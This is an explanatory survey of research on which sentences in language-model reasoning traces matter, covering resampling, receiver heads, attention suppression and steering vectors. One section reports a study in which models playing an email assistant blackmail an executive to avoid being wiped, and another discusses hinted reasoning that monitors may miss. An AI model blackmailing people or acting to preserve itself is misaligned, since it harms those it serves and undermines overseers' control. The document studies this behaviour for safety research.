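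The resampling results for this trace fit that account. The share of rollouts that reached 19 fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumped at sentence 13, where the model proposes the conversion. No other sentence in the trace had a higher counterfactual importance, but forced answers did not reveal it. Bogdan and colleagues list five of the sentences that the model wrote when it had to replace sentence 13. Two led to the right answer, and one of those also proposed a conversion to decimal. One of the three that led to a wrong answer gave the first digit as 0110, with the leading zero visible. Sentence 12 had also raised the issue of leading zeros, but accuracy was still falling at that point. In this trace, then, switching to a method that didn't depend on the doubtful step helped the model more than doubting the answer for the right reason.

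The ranking's reliability depends partly on noise. The context largely determines what a calculation sentence says, so fewer of its replacements pass the filter. Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores based on fewer than about ten such replacements are unreliable. But small samples usually make an estimated KL divergence too high, which should, if anything, move calculations up the ranking. Calculations still rank low, so small samples probably don't explain the result.

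Position in the trace is harder to rule out as an explanation. Problem setup sentences come about a tenth of the way through on average and score fairly high. Final answers come about nine tenths of the way through and score lowest. Self-checking sentences mostly fall in the second half and also score low. A sentence near the end has little left to change, whatever its function, so part of the difference between categories may reflect when they occur.

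Bogdan and colleagues note the problem of overdetermined steps, which the model would reach by several routes. If the model had not expressed its doubt in sentence 12, it might have done so three sentences later, so sentence 12 would get a low score even if the doubt was essential to the solution. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) later addressed this problem in *Thought Branches* with a measure they call resilience.

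The measure also takes a lot of compute. The rollouts that keep one sentence also serve as the rollouts that replace the next, so 100 per sentence are enough, but an average trace still needs about 14,400. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, an ICML 2026 paper, says resampling takes too much compute to use at scale and instead trains small probes to predict a sentence's importance from the model's activations.

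### Effects of one sentence on another

The same rollouts can show which sentences lead to which later ones. For a later sentence F in the original trace, Bogdan and colleagues compute

importance(Sᵢ → F) = P(F occurs | trace keeps Sᵢ) − P(F occurs | a different sentence replaces Sᵢ).

F "occurs" in a rollout if the rollout contains a sentence with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to it. A positive score means that Sᵢ makes F more likely, and a negative score means that it makes F less likely. (The formula only counts replacements that differ in meaning, but the pseudocode in the paper's appendix has no such step, so anyone who reimplements the measure has to choose between them.)

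The main illustration is a problem about a book with 488 numbered pages, which asks how many more 4s than 8s the page numbers contain. A sentence stating a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of the next planning step, "Starting with the 4's", by 0.39. Much later, the model subtracted its totals, 187 − 98 = 89, and wrote that this seemed a large difference. That sentence raised by 0.32 the probability that the model would go through every step again, and raised the probability of each of four later checks by about 0.25.

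The checks didn't correct the model's error. It had counted 48 fours in the units place, but there are 49, so the right answer is 90. One of the last checks went over the hundreds place, where the count was already correct, and it raised the probability of the trace's final answer by 0.41. A sentence can therefore strongly influence the answer without improving the reasoning. The KL divergence in counterfactual importance also measures only how far the answers move, not whether they move towards the right one.

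### Receiver heads

Resampling needs only the model's text, but Bogdan and colleagues also looked for signs of important sentences in the model's attention heads. An attention head is a component that lets the model draw on earlier tokens while it processes the current one. For each token, the head distributes a total weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has 40 heads in each of its 48 layers, or 1,920 in all.

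For every head, Bogdan and colleagues first averaged the weights between tokens to get a weight for each pair of sentences. They then calculated how much attention each sentence receives on average from later sentences, leaving out its close neighbours. This gives one score per sentence, and the question is whether a few sentences stand out. They measured this by the kurtosis of the scores,

kurtosis = (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − x̄)⁴ / s⁴,

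where x̄ is the mean score and s the standard deviation. Because of the fourth power, a few extreme values raise it sharply. If a head gives half of 100 sentences a high score and half a low one, the kurtosis is 1. If it singles out one sentence and treats the other 99 alike, the kurtosis is about 98. Bogdan and colleagues call heads with a high kurtosis receiver heads, and the sentences that these heads single out broadcasting sentences.

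Whether a head is a receiver head seems fairly stable across problems. When Bogdan and colleagues split the problems into two halves and calculated each head's kurtosis in both, the two values correlated at r = .67. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average pairwise correlation of .60. The average for randomly chosen heads was .45, so receiver heads agree only somewhat more than heads in general do.

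These heads attended most to planning, uncertainty and self-checking sentences, and very little to calculations. This matches the resampling results for planning and uncertainty, but self-checking sentences had low counterfactual importance despite the attention they received. Later sentences may attend to a check even if it changed nothing. Across all sentences, the attention a sentence got from receiver heads correlated only weakly with its effect on distant later sentences in the rollouts (a mean rank correlation of .22), although the correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 traces. Attention scores take much less compute than rollouts, so they are useful for a first look.

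In the hexadecimal trace, the peaks in receiver-head attention divide the text into recognisable blocks, in which the model sets up the conversion, carries it out, works out the number of bits, flags the disagreement with 20, and checks each calculation. The division looks sensible, but it is Bogdan and colleagues' own interpretation of the peaks, and a single trace can't show how often such peaks match real steps.

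Attention weights alone don't prove that a head matters for the answer, so Bogdan and colleagues also switched off receiver heads. They used 32 MATH problems that the model solved between 10% and 90% of the time and ran each one 16 times. As a control, they switched off the same number of other heads in the same layers, because receiver heads are more common in late layers and layer alone could have explained the result.

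| Heads switched off | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

With 128 heads off, accuracy did not differ significantly from the baseline. The difference of almost ten points at 512 heads is significant (p = .02), and it remains when runs that hit the 16,384-token limit without an answer are excluded. But 512 is more than a quarter of the model's heads, and switching off other heads caused most of the same drop in accuracy. The experiment supports the claim that receiver heads matter more than the average head, but it doesn't isolate a small mechanism on which the reasoning depends.

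Position distorts these scores too, as Bogdan and colleagues discuss in an appendix. Each token's attention weights sum to 1. Early in a trace, there may be only two broadcasting sentences to share that attention, and a hundred sentences in there may be ten, so late sentences tend to get lower scores. But sentences also attend more to nearby text, which raises the scores of late sentences because all the sentences that follow them are fairly close. There is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out, and leaving out close neighbours corrects for only part of the second. Bogdan and colleagues say that exploratory analyses gave no sign that position invalidates their findings, but they don't present those analyses. They also used different numbers of top heads in different parts of the paper (16, 32 or 64), which leaves some room for choosing the number that gives the clearest results.

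### Blocking attention to a sentence

The remaining method, attention suppression, tests whether one sentence depends directly on another. Bogdan and colleagues leave the text of the trace unchanged but prevent all later tokens from attending to one chosen sentence, in every head and layer. They again use KL divergence to compare the model's next-token probabilities at each later token with and without this suppression. They average the logarithm of the divergence over the tokens of each later sentence, which gives a score for every pair of sentences.

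Resampling also detects indirect links. If sentence 12 leads to sentence 43, and sentence 43 leads to sentence 65, then replacing sentence 12 may also make sentence 65 disappear, and resampling will record a link between 12 and 65. Under suppression, sentence 43 stays in the text and the model can still read it, so a link shows up only if sentence 65 draws directly on sentence 12. Repetition can therefore hide a dependency under suppression. In the hexadecimal trace, sentence 32 arrives at 419,430 and sentence 33 repeats the number, so the model can still take it from sentence 33 when sentence 32 is blocked.

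In the hexadecimal trace, the strongest links form two patterns. In the first, the doubt about the 20-bit answer (sentence 12) connects to the new result of 19 (43), which connects to the question of why the two answers differ (65). Sentence 12 also connects directly to the explanation (66). In the second, which concerns the decimal value, sentence 32 connects to the decision to check that value (46) and to the conclusion that it was correct (59). A careful reader of the transcript would draw similar links, which is reassuring, but it also means there was little chance of the method revealing anything unexpected in this example.

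Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that suppression creates a situation that did not occur in training, where the text contains a sentence the model cannot attend to. Some of the change in the model's predictions may be a reaction to this gap rather than to the loss of the sentence's content. They therefore compared the suppression scores with the resampling scores, which don't have this problem. The two correlated positively in 19 of the 20 traces, with a mean rank correlation of .20. For sentences fewer than five apart, the mean rose to .34, which makes sense because effects between nearby sentences are more likely to be direct.

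Bogdan and colleagues call these correlations substantial, given that the two methods measure partly different things and that resampling is noisy. That seems generous, because a correlation of .20 means that one method's ranking only weakly predicts the other's. It is good evidence that both methods pick up something real in common, but a link that appears only under suppression needs checking by other means. They also didn't break the suppression scores down by sentence category, so those scores don't test their finding about plans and doubts.

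### Other models and other kinds of reasoning

Bogdan and colleagues repeated the resampling experiment on a second distill, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using the same ten problems and again 20 traces. Planning and uncertainty sentences again had higher counterfactual importance than calculation and fact-retrieval sentences. They conclude that the pattern reflects fundamental properties of chain-of-thought reasoning that are not specific to one model.

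The Llama distill doesn't provide enough evidence that the result holds beyond R1's distills. Llama has a different architecture and developer from Qwen, so the result is not peculiar to Qwen. But both distills learned from the same traces, and if those traces open each new approach with a plan or a "Wait", both will have learned to do the same. Models from other training pipelines would provide a better test.

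The results for attention heads carried over less well to the Llama distill. It also has heads that focus attention on a few sentences, and more of that attention goes to the same three categories. The differences were small, so Bogdan and colleagues averaged over 64 heads to show them, compared with 16 for the Qwen distill. The heads were no more common in late layers than in earlier ones. Bogdan and colleagues didn't run attention suppression on this model.

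They also tested whether receiver heads are a product of reasoning training by feeding the traces to the ordinary Qwen model of the same size. The most-attended sentences got 1.8 times as much attention from receiver heads in the distill as in the ordinary model. They found no such difference between the Llama distill and its ordinary counterpart. In the main text, they suggest that stronger narrowing of attention may be specific to reasoning models, but in the appendix they call this conclusion "somewhat tenuous", which fits the mixed results better.

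*Thought Anchors in Reasoning vs Non-Reasoning Models*, a blog post from January 2026, examines the same question in newer models by comparing Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a reasoning model, with Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT, a non-reasoning model. Receiver heads in the Qwen model are concentrated in the second half of the network, while in Gemma kurtosis peaks early and stays low afterwards. About 1% of heads qualify in each model, but only because the post defines receiver heads by a percentile. The two models also have different developers and architectures, so the difference in where the heads are located may have nothing to do with reasoning training.

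It is less clear whether plans matter most outside mathematics. In *Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz applied the methods to legal reasoning in a five-day project for ARENA, a training programme in AI safety research. They also found thought anchors, but these were mainly sentences that retrieve facts. This is plausible, since the answer to a legal question often depends on which facts or rules someone brings up, while a calculation follows from the chosen method. Attention correlated only weakly with causal importance. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, they found receiver heads concentrated in late layers, a pattern Bogdan and colleagues had not seen. Five days is very little time for such work, so these results are mainly a reason to repeat the experiment on something other than mathematics.

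Bogdan and colleagues published their rollouts and an interactive tool that displays each trace as a network of sentences. *Exploration of counterfactual importance and attention heads* took one problem from this collection and tested whether switching off receiver heads changes the counterfactual importance of planning and uncertainty sentences. It used both distills from the original paper and then Qwen3-14B, where it found no significant effect. With one problem and 12 rollouts, compared with the 100 per sentence that Bogdan and colleagues used, the test could have detected only a very large effect.

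## Later resampling studies and the models they used

Researchers extended resampling beyond the R1 distills within four months of *Thought Anchors*. *Thought Branches* (Macar et al., October 2025) applied it to four large reasoning models, including R1-0528. Studies from 2026 mostly use Qwen3 and other newer models. Researchers still used the distills for hint experiments and for work on receiver heads. The later work also shows that the measured importance of a single sentence is often too noisy to trust.

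### Whether self-preservation drives blackmail

Bogdan and colleagues had measured how much a sentence shifts a mathematical answer, and Macar and colleagues asked whether the reasons a model gives for a harmful decision cause that decision. They adapted a scenario by Anthropic researchers in which the model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a company's email. Alex reads that Kyle Johnson, the new technology chief, will wipe it at 5 pm, that nobody else can stop this, and that Johnson is having an affair. Models sometimes threaten to expose him, and their traces contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival."

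The four models were R1-0528, Qwen3-235B-A22B, NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron-Ultra and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model identified in the paper only as "qwen-32b". For each model, Macar and colleagues generated 20 traces that led to blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the responses into six outcomes, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labelled each sentence by function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, planning or self-preservation.

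The original measure, counterfactual importance, gave all these categories similar scores. Macar and colleagues blame the models' habit of coming back to an idea after a researcher has removed it. They therefore count how often an idea comes back, which they call its resilience:

1. They remove the sentence and let the model continue from that point.
2. They search the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the original.
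3. If the two are similar enough, they add one to the count, move to the new sentence and resample from there.
4. They stop when nothing in the new text is similar enough.

They then compute a stricter score, counterfactual++ importance, from only those rollouts in which the idea never comes back:

importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ].

As before, A stands for the outcomes when the trace keeps the sentence Sᵢ and A′ for the outcomes after resampling. Tⱼ is now any sentence from position i onwards. Suppose 90% of rollouts end in blackmail when the trace keeps a sentence. In 100 resampled rollouts, the model replaces that sentence with something different. It returns to the idea later in 60 of them, and 90% of those end in blackmail. In the other 40 it doesn't return to the idea, and 40% of those end in blackmail. The original measure uses all 100 rollouts, of which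 70% end in blackmail, and gives 0.15 nats. The stricter measure uses only the 40 rollouts without the idea and gives 0.75 nats.

Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003 nats. A fall in the blackmail rate from 90% to 88% would produce a divergence that small, and two batches of 100 rollouts often differ by more than that by chance. Planning sentences scored highest. When Macar and colleagues inserted self-preservation sentences into traces, the blackmail rate hardly changed.

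They conclude that such sentences work more as after-the-fact justification than as a cause of blackmail. Models from three developers agree, which makes this more convincing than a result from the distills alone. But the model can still read in the prompt's emails that it is about to be wiped, so deleting a sentence about survival doesn't remove the threat. The experiment shows that stating the motive makes little difference, but not whether the model has it. Macar and colleagues express a similar reservation because their methods don't look inside the model.

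The high score for planning is less informative than it looks, because a trace that never again contains anything like "email Kyle and threaten to expose the affair" is almost by definition unlikely to end in blackmail. The result for self-preservation is not circular in this way, because a model can easily blackmail someone without mentioning its own survival.

### Why edits should come from the model itself

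Researchers had often tested whether reasoning text matters by inserting a handwritten sentence and checking whether the answer changed. Macar and colleagues call such an edit off-policy, meaning the model would not plausibly have written it at that point. An on-policy edit is one the model could have written.

They compared off-policy and on-policy edits in the blackmail scenario and in a similar one about whistleblowing. Each edit used a sentence that might make the model reconsider, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or taken from another trace, by either the same model or a different one. For the on-policy edits, they sampled many sentences at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning.

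Off-policy edits had effects close to zero, while on-policy edits had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing. A model's continuation depends only on the text so far, so a given sentence has the same effect whoever wrote it. The difference must therefore come from what the sentences say and how well they fit the preceding text. One trace included speculation that Johnson's lover might have his passcode. The on-policy sentence "However, that's speculative" responded to that idea, and in one continuation the model switched to a different plan. In another trace, the handwritten sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this" followed a plain statement about who could start the wipe, and the model carried on.

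The model's immediate reactions differ less than its final decisions. In the blackmail traces, it ignored 11.4% of the on-policy sentences and about a quarter of the off-policy ones. It changed its plan after 67.4% of the on-policy sentences, compared with 62.0% to 64.7% for the three off-policy types. On mathematics problems, it ignored 32.3% of on-policy sentences but only 9.2% of handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. Their warning therefore applies mainly to decisions, and handwritten edits may still be adequate in mathematics, the subject of *Thought Anchors*.

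### How an unmentioned hint affects a trace

To study hints, Macar and colleagues went back to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the main model in *Thought Anchors*. They reused Chua and Evans's exam questions, which include a professor's supposed opinion as a hint, but examined how the hint affects a trace that never mentions it.

They ran the distill on each question 100 times with a hint towards a wrong answer and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions where the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each question, they hand-picked one trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then cut this trace after its first sentence, placed the fragment in a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations. They repeated this with the cut after the second sentence, the third, and so on to the end.

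The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as the fragment grew longer, rather than jumping at one badly flawed step, so the bias had built up over many sentences. For most questions, the distill also didn't correct itself once the hint was gone, so it probably couldn't easily recognise the biased reasoning as wrong. Across all the traces, "Wait" was 30% rarer with a hint than without, which suggests that the hint made the distill less inclined to recheck its work.

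Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", as opposed to a false justification for an answer the model has already chosen. They add that hints usually fail to change the answer, which would be odd if the model adopted the hint and argued backwards from it. If they are right, a trace may contain no single false sentence for a monitor to find.

The gradual rise is weaker evidence than the drop in "Wait". Macar and colleagues chose traces that ended in the hinted answer, and longer fragments of such traces will tend to lead to that answer again, with or without a hint. Comparing these traces with unhinted ones that reach the same wrong answer would show how much of the rise comes from the hint.

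A personal blog post, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, later placed the distill's traces in two smaller models and reported in its title that the bias carries over. The experiment still depended on text that the R1 distill had written and that Macar and colleagues had already selected.

### What sways a model that screens résumés

Macar and colleagues also studied Qwen3-8B, which they asked to decide whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. They chose this model because its answers varied a lot, as resampling requires. They submitted each of eight résumés under four names that suggested a Black or White woman or man.

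The researchers generated 500 traces for each résumé and name, resampled once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences together. They measured each group's effect as the average change in the share of "yes" decisions after a sentence from that group. Reminders that the question is only whether to interview raised this share for all eight résumés, by as much as 7.5 percentage points. A remark that one candidate was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points.

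Macar and colleagues report that sentences calling a candidate overqualified were among the most damaging, but their detailed results are less consistent. "So maybe he's too senior" lowered the share by 2.7 points for one résumé, while "So maybe he's overqualified" raised it by about one point for four others. Perhaps earlier sentences about seniority had already done the damage, so stating the conclusion added little.

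The traces almost never mention race or gender, but the names still affected which sentences the model wrote. Sentences that appeared more often for Black women than for White men tended to favour an interview (r = .25). In a separate statistical model, the sentences in the traces accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions, although the result was significant for only five of the eight résumés. That figure comes from correlations across traces rather than resampling, so it is weaker causal evidence than the effects of the sentence groups.

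### Measured importance in Qwen3

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) asked whether a reader can tell from the text which steps of a trace matter. They begin with two similar steps from one geometry solution. In the first, the model suspects an error in the problem setup, and its probability of reaching its final answer doesn't change. In the second, it suspects an error in the coordinates of point A, finds one, and that probability rises from about 52% to 94%.

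They call this change in probability the step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

A(step) = P(final answer | trace up to and including the step) − P(final answer | trace before the step).

The "final answer" is the answer the original trace ended with, whether or not it was correct. Unlike a KL divergence, advantage can be negative, which happens when a step makes the model less likely to reach this answer.

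Advantage also counts the rollouts in which the model repeats the step, which counterfactual importance filters out. If the model writes exactly the same step with probability π, the advantage over all other steps is

A_other(step) = A(step) / (1 − π).

With an advantage of 0.05 and π = 0.8, this comes to 0.25. An essential step can therefore have almost no advantage if the model was nearly certain to take it. Du and colleagues accept this because they want to know where a trace changes course, not which steps the solution logically requires.

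They took 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks and generated ten responses to each with the 1.7B, 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3. They then sampled 50 rollouts after every step. A step is usually a block of text between blank lines, so it can hold several sentences. To save compute, they mostly switched off Qwen3's thinking mode, which produces the long reasoning traces. They ran only the 1.7B model with thinking mode on, using three of the benchmarks and leaving out traces of more than 600 steps.

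For this thinking model, steps that calculate or express uncertainty were most often important in correct responses. *Thought Anchors* also ranked uncertainty high. However, it ranked calculation low, and planning doesn't stand out in the Qwen3 results. The two studies differ in model, measure and size of step, so it isn't clear which difference explains the differing results. The claim that plans matter more than calculations has not carried over directly from the distills to Qwen3.

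Du and colleagues also tracked the probability of a correct answer through each response. For the 1.7B model, it was above one half at every step in 24% of responses with thinking off and 61% with thinking on. They conclude that thinking helps mainly because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". That goes too far, because each rollout from the first step still includes all the reasoning that follows. A high starting probability shows that the model reliably solves the problem when it reasons, but it may still need the reasoning to do so.

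### How often a sentence's score replicates

With 50 rollouts on each side of a step, chance alone can produce large differences. Du and colleagues calculate that in the worst case, when the probability is near one half, a standard test needs an effect of about 0.28 to detect it 80% of the time. Detecting an effect of 0.1 would take about 392 rollouts at each point. By the same formula, the 100 rollouts in *Thought Anchors* are enough to detect a difference of about 0.20.

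They solve this by looking for lasting changes. An algorithm divides the trace into stretches where the probability stays roughly constant and pools all the rollouts within each stretch, so a stretch of 25 steps has 1,250 rollouts. They call a step consequential if it marks a boundary between two stretches, the probability of a jump larger than 0.1 is at least 95%, and the data place the jump at that exact step. Of the 17,310 boundaries the algorithm found, 7,563 qualified.

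To test whether such labels are stable, they split the 50 rollouts at each point into two random halves, selected steps using one half, and checked them against the other. They did the same with an ordinary test that compares only the rollouts just before and just after each step.

| | Pooling across stretches | Testing each step separately |
|---|---|---|
| Selected steps confirmed by the other half | 97–99% | 10–36% |
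| Direction of the effect agrees | over 98% | 51–69% |
| Effect size in the other half, relative to the first | 0.93–0.98 | 0.15–0.59 |

Testing each step separately worked worst on the thinking model's long traces, where only about 10% of the selected steps replicated. With hundreds of steps to test, some will show a large difference by chance, and that difference will be much smaller in a second sample.

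These percentages don't apply directly to *Thought Anchors*, because Bogdan and colleagues used more rollouts and a different measure. But the same problem affects any list of the most important sentences in a trace. Their traces were long, and the filter for meaning leaves fewer rollouts per sentence, so some sentences probably rank near the top by chance. The averages for whole categories are more reliable because they combine many sentences, so the finding about plans and uncertainty is better supported than a claim that one particular sentence was the turning point.

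Pooling has its own weakness because it assumes that changes are sudden. In simulations where the probability rose gradually over ten steps, the method still attributed the rise to a single step 67% of the time. Du and colleagues found signs of gradual changes in 13.0% of the thinking model's traces. The traces that Macar and colleagues transplanted also changed gradually, so pooling would be a poor choice for studying them.

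### Whether a reader can find the important steps

Du and colleagues next gave four language models the question, the correct answer and the full response, and asked them to rate each step's advantage. In responses from the 1.7B model with thinking off, only 1.8% of steps were consequential. They scored the ratings by the area under the precision–recall curve, where random guessing gets about 0.02. They estimate that a perfect judge would get only about 0.6 because the labels are noisy. The best of the four models, Qwen3.6-27B, got 0.065.

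Training models specifically to recognise consequential steps helped, but mostly with responses that ended in a wrong answer. The trained models scored 0.28 to 0.30 on those responses, compared with 0.065 to 0.10 on correct ones. Part of this gap may arise because the consequential step in a wrong response is often the one that states the final answer.

Labels such as "planning" or "uncertainty" describe a sentence's function, but the two geometry steps show that sentences with the same function can differ greatly in effect. A person or safety monitor reading only the text of a trace may well flag a suspicious sentence but can't reliably determine whether it influenced the outcome.

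In the same paper, Du and colleagues ran a hint experiment that complements the one by Macar and colleagues. They gave the 1.7B thinking model 100 online posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly. Without a hint, 58% of the responses contained a consequential step. When the prompt added that an expert thought the author was not in the wrong, only 15% did. Du and colleagues left the hint in the prompt, so the model usually favored the suggested answer from the start and later steps could change little. Macar and colleagues removed the hint and measured the effect of the reasoning text alone. The two results are compatible, since a trace can contain biased reasoning that isn't needed to reach the suggested answer while the hint is still in the prompt.

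### Other studies from 2026

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, questioned whether traces contain breakthroughs at all. He used two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, on 89 mathematics problems. He cut each trace at several points and sampled short continuations. A sudden rise in success may only mean that the remaining work now fits within the token limit, not that the trace contains a breakthrough, so Bulut also let the models start again from scratch with the same total number of tokens. He classified only one of the 178 combinations of model and problem as a case where the partial trace had value that fresh computation couldn't supply. Continuing the trace did better than starting again in all nine cases where he could match the budgets exactly, so the existing reasoning mostly saved computation. Bogdan and colleagues let their rollouts run to a final answer,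 which largely avoids the problem of short limits, but didn't compare the results with fresh attempts.

Bulut also used a public collection of 192,000 responses from R1 to check claims that a model's early activations reveal whether it will succeed. A score based only on how often R1 solved each problem in its other attempts separated right from wrong responses with an AUROC of 0.873, where 0.5 is chance, which is as good as many published results from activations. He then reconstructed one of the published tests on data from the R1 family, using only the first four tokens. It reached 0.849 across problems but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem, so it had detected which problems were hard rather than which attempts would succeed. R1 was useful for this work because so many of its responses were already public.

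In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop others from training models on published traces, which is how DeepSeek made the distills. Their method uses receiver heads to find influential sentences and deletes some of them after the model has finished, so the model's answer stays the same. They tested it on traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Gemma 3 12B and report that models trained on the edited traces learned less.

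They also checked whether a model trained on the distill's mathematics traces would attend to the same sentences. The rank correlation between the two models' attention scores was 0.70 before training and 0.78 after, so most of the agreement must come from something other than distillation, perhaps features of the text that many models attend to. The experiment doesn't test whether those sentences affect the answer, and in *Thought Anchors* receiver-head attention predicted measured effects only weakly.

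*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests whether a result about altered reasoning steps holds in a second model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. It describes the distill as trained by reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek's account contradicts this. It alters the numbered steps that the distill writes after its reasoning trace ends, so the results concern the written solution, not the trace. In this set-up, the distill scored 38.5% on a set of school mathematics problems for which DeepSeek's published figure is about 85%. The replication is therefore weak evidence about how the distill normally reasons.

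The table lists the models in these studies and in *ARBOR* (2026), which tries to locate the point where a long trace goes wrong.

| Study | Models | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Bogdan and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Which sentences determine a mathematical answer? |
| Macar and colleagues, blackmail | R1-0528, Qwen3-235B-A22B, Llama-Nemotron-Ultra, "qwen-32b" | Do stated motives cause the decision? |
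| Macar and colleagues, hints | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | How does an unmentioned hint affect the trace? |
| Macar and colleagues, résumés | Qwen3-8B | Which sentences sway a hiring decision? |
| Hartman and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Gemma 3 12B | Does deleting influential sentences hinder distillation? |
| Bulut | Gemma-4 E4B, Ministral-3 3B, public R1 responses | Do traces contain real breakthroughs? |
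| *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, replication | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | When does altering a step change the answer? |
| Du and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B | Can a reader tell which steps matter? |
| *ARBOR* | Qwen3-1.7B, 8B and 32B | Where does a long trace go wrong? |

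## Experiments on backtracking and uncertainty directions

Resampling can show what a sentence changes, but not what inside the model led to it. Several groups therefore searched the activations of R1's distilled models for the source of two behaviors that distinguish reasoning models, backtracking and expressing uncertainty. They found that adding a single vector to the activations can make a distilled model backtrack more often. It is much less clear what such a vector represents, partly because several experiments rely on the word "wait" to identify backtracking.

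### Extracting a direction by difference of means

The usual way to find such a vector is the difference of means. A researcher averages the activations from examples where the model shows a behaviour, averages those from a comparison set, and subtracts:

u = (1/|D₊|) · Σ a(p) over p in D₊ − (1/|D₋|) · Σ a(p) over p in D₋.

D₊ holds the examples with the behaviour, D₋ is the comparison set, and a(p) is the activation at a chosen layer for example p. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for backtracking and (1, 1) for the comparison set. The difference is (2, 0), so the direction lies entirely along the first number. The method needs no training, but the direction includes everything that differs on average between the two sets. If backtracking sentences usually begin with "Wait", the direction may reflect that word as well as the backtracking itself.

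Venhoff and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 tasks in ten categories, from mathematical logic to lateral thinking. They ran three distilled models (Qwen-1.5B, Qwen-14B and Llama-8B) on these tasks at temperature 0 and capped each response at 1,000 tokens, which cut longer traces off after their opening part. GPT-4o then divided each trace into stretches with one of six labels: initialising (restating the task), deduction, adding knowledge, example testing, uncertainty estimation and backtracking. Venhoff and colleagues steered only the last four, because ordinary models also do the first two.

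For each behaviour, D₊ was the set of traces that contained it, and D₋ was the whole dataset. They averaged the activations over the labelled stretch, up to ten tokens, and the token just before it, where the model is about to start the behaviour. They then rescaled each vector to the length of the average activation at its layer.

One example from Venhoff and colleagues is a riddle about something that has cities but no houses (a map). GPT-4o labelled "Wait, perhaps it refers to something that displays cities" as backtracking and "That might be a stretch, though" as uncertainty. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes mislabels sentences. In this example, the labelled text also contains several sentences missing from the original response as printed, including the only one labelled as uncertainty. Either the researchers shortened the original, or GPT-4o added sentences while copying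 it.

### Choosing a layer by attribution patching

The difference of means gives one candidate vector per layer, so the next step is to find the layer where it has the most effect. Activation patching does this directly. A researcher replaces an activation during a run and records how much some measure L of the model's output changes. This takes a separate run for every replacement, so Venhoff and colleagues used a cheaper estimate called attribution patching:

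ΔL ≈ (a_patched − a) · ∂L/∂a.

The gradient ∂L/∂a measures how quickly L changes as each number in the activation changes, and one backward pass through the network computes it for all layers. Here the patched activation is a + u, so the estimated change in L is u · ∂L/∂a. With u = (2, 0) and a gradient of (0.3, −1), the estimate is 0.6. This linear estimate is most reliable for small changes, but these vectors are as long as an average activation.

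Venhoff and colleagues give the KL divergence of the next-token predictions as their measure, but the estimate would then be zero. Before any vector is added, the divergence from the model's unaltered output is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero. They must have used a variant that they don't describe. Their choice of layer doesn't depend on this estimate alone, since they also tested the chosen vectors by steering.

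They selected these layers:

| Behaviour | Llama-8B | Qwen-1.5B | Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 12 | 17 | 29 |
| Uncertainty estimation | 12 | 18 | 29 |
| Example testing | 12 | 15 | 29 |
| Adding knowledge | 12 | 18 | 24 |

The Llama distill also scored high in its first layers, but the vectors there closely resembled the input vectors of particular tokens. Venhoff and colleagues excluded those layers because they wanted directions for behaviours rather than for particular tokens.

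### Steering three distills

A direction could accompany backtracking without contributing to it. Steering tests this by comparing ordinary runs with steered ones.

Venhoff and colleagues steered the distills on 50 tasks they had not used to extract the vectors. Adding the vectors increased backtracking, uncertainty and example testing, and subtracting them reduced all three. The text of the paper gives no effect sizes. It also doesn't report whether the answers became more or less accurate, so it's unclear whether the extra backtracking was useful. GPT-4o produced the labels used both to define the vectors and to measure their effect, so a consistent error in what it counts as backtracking would affect both.

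Most of the vectors pointed in clearly different directions, but those for uncertainty and backtracking overlapped moderately. Venhoff and colleagues attributed the overlap to models expressing doubt before they backtrack, but still regarded the two as separate mechanisms. They left open whether their findings hold for models trained by reinforcement learning, a question that other researchers took up in 2026.

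### A backtracking direction from the base model

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked whether the backtracking direction existed before DeepSeek trained the distill. They compared R1-Distill-Llama-8B with its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. The distill generated traces for 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked where the distill backtracked. Ward and colleagues then fed the same traces to both models and extracted a direction from each.

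They also took activations from earlier in the text. The best window was 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually around the start of the previous sentence. At layer 10, the most effective layer, vectors from this window worked better than vectors from the backtracking itself. The model had not yet written "wait" at that point, so these vectors can't simply reflect the word's presence.

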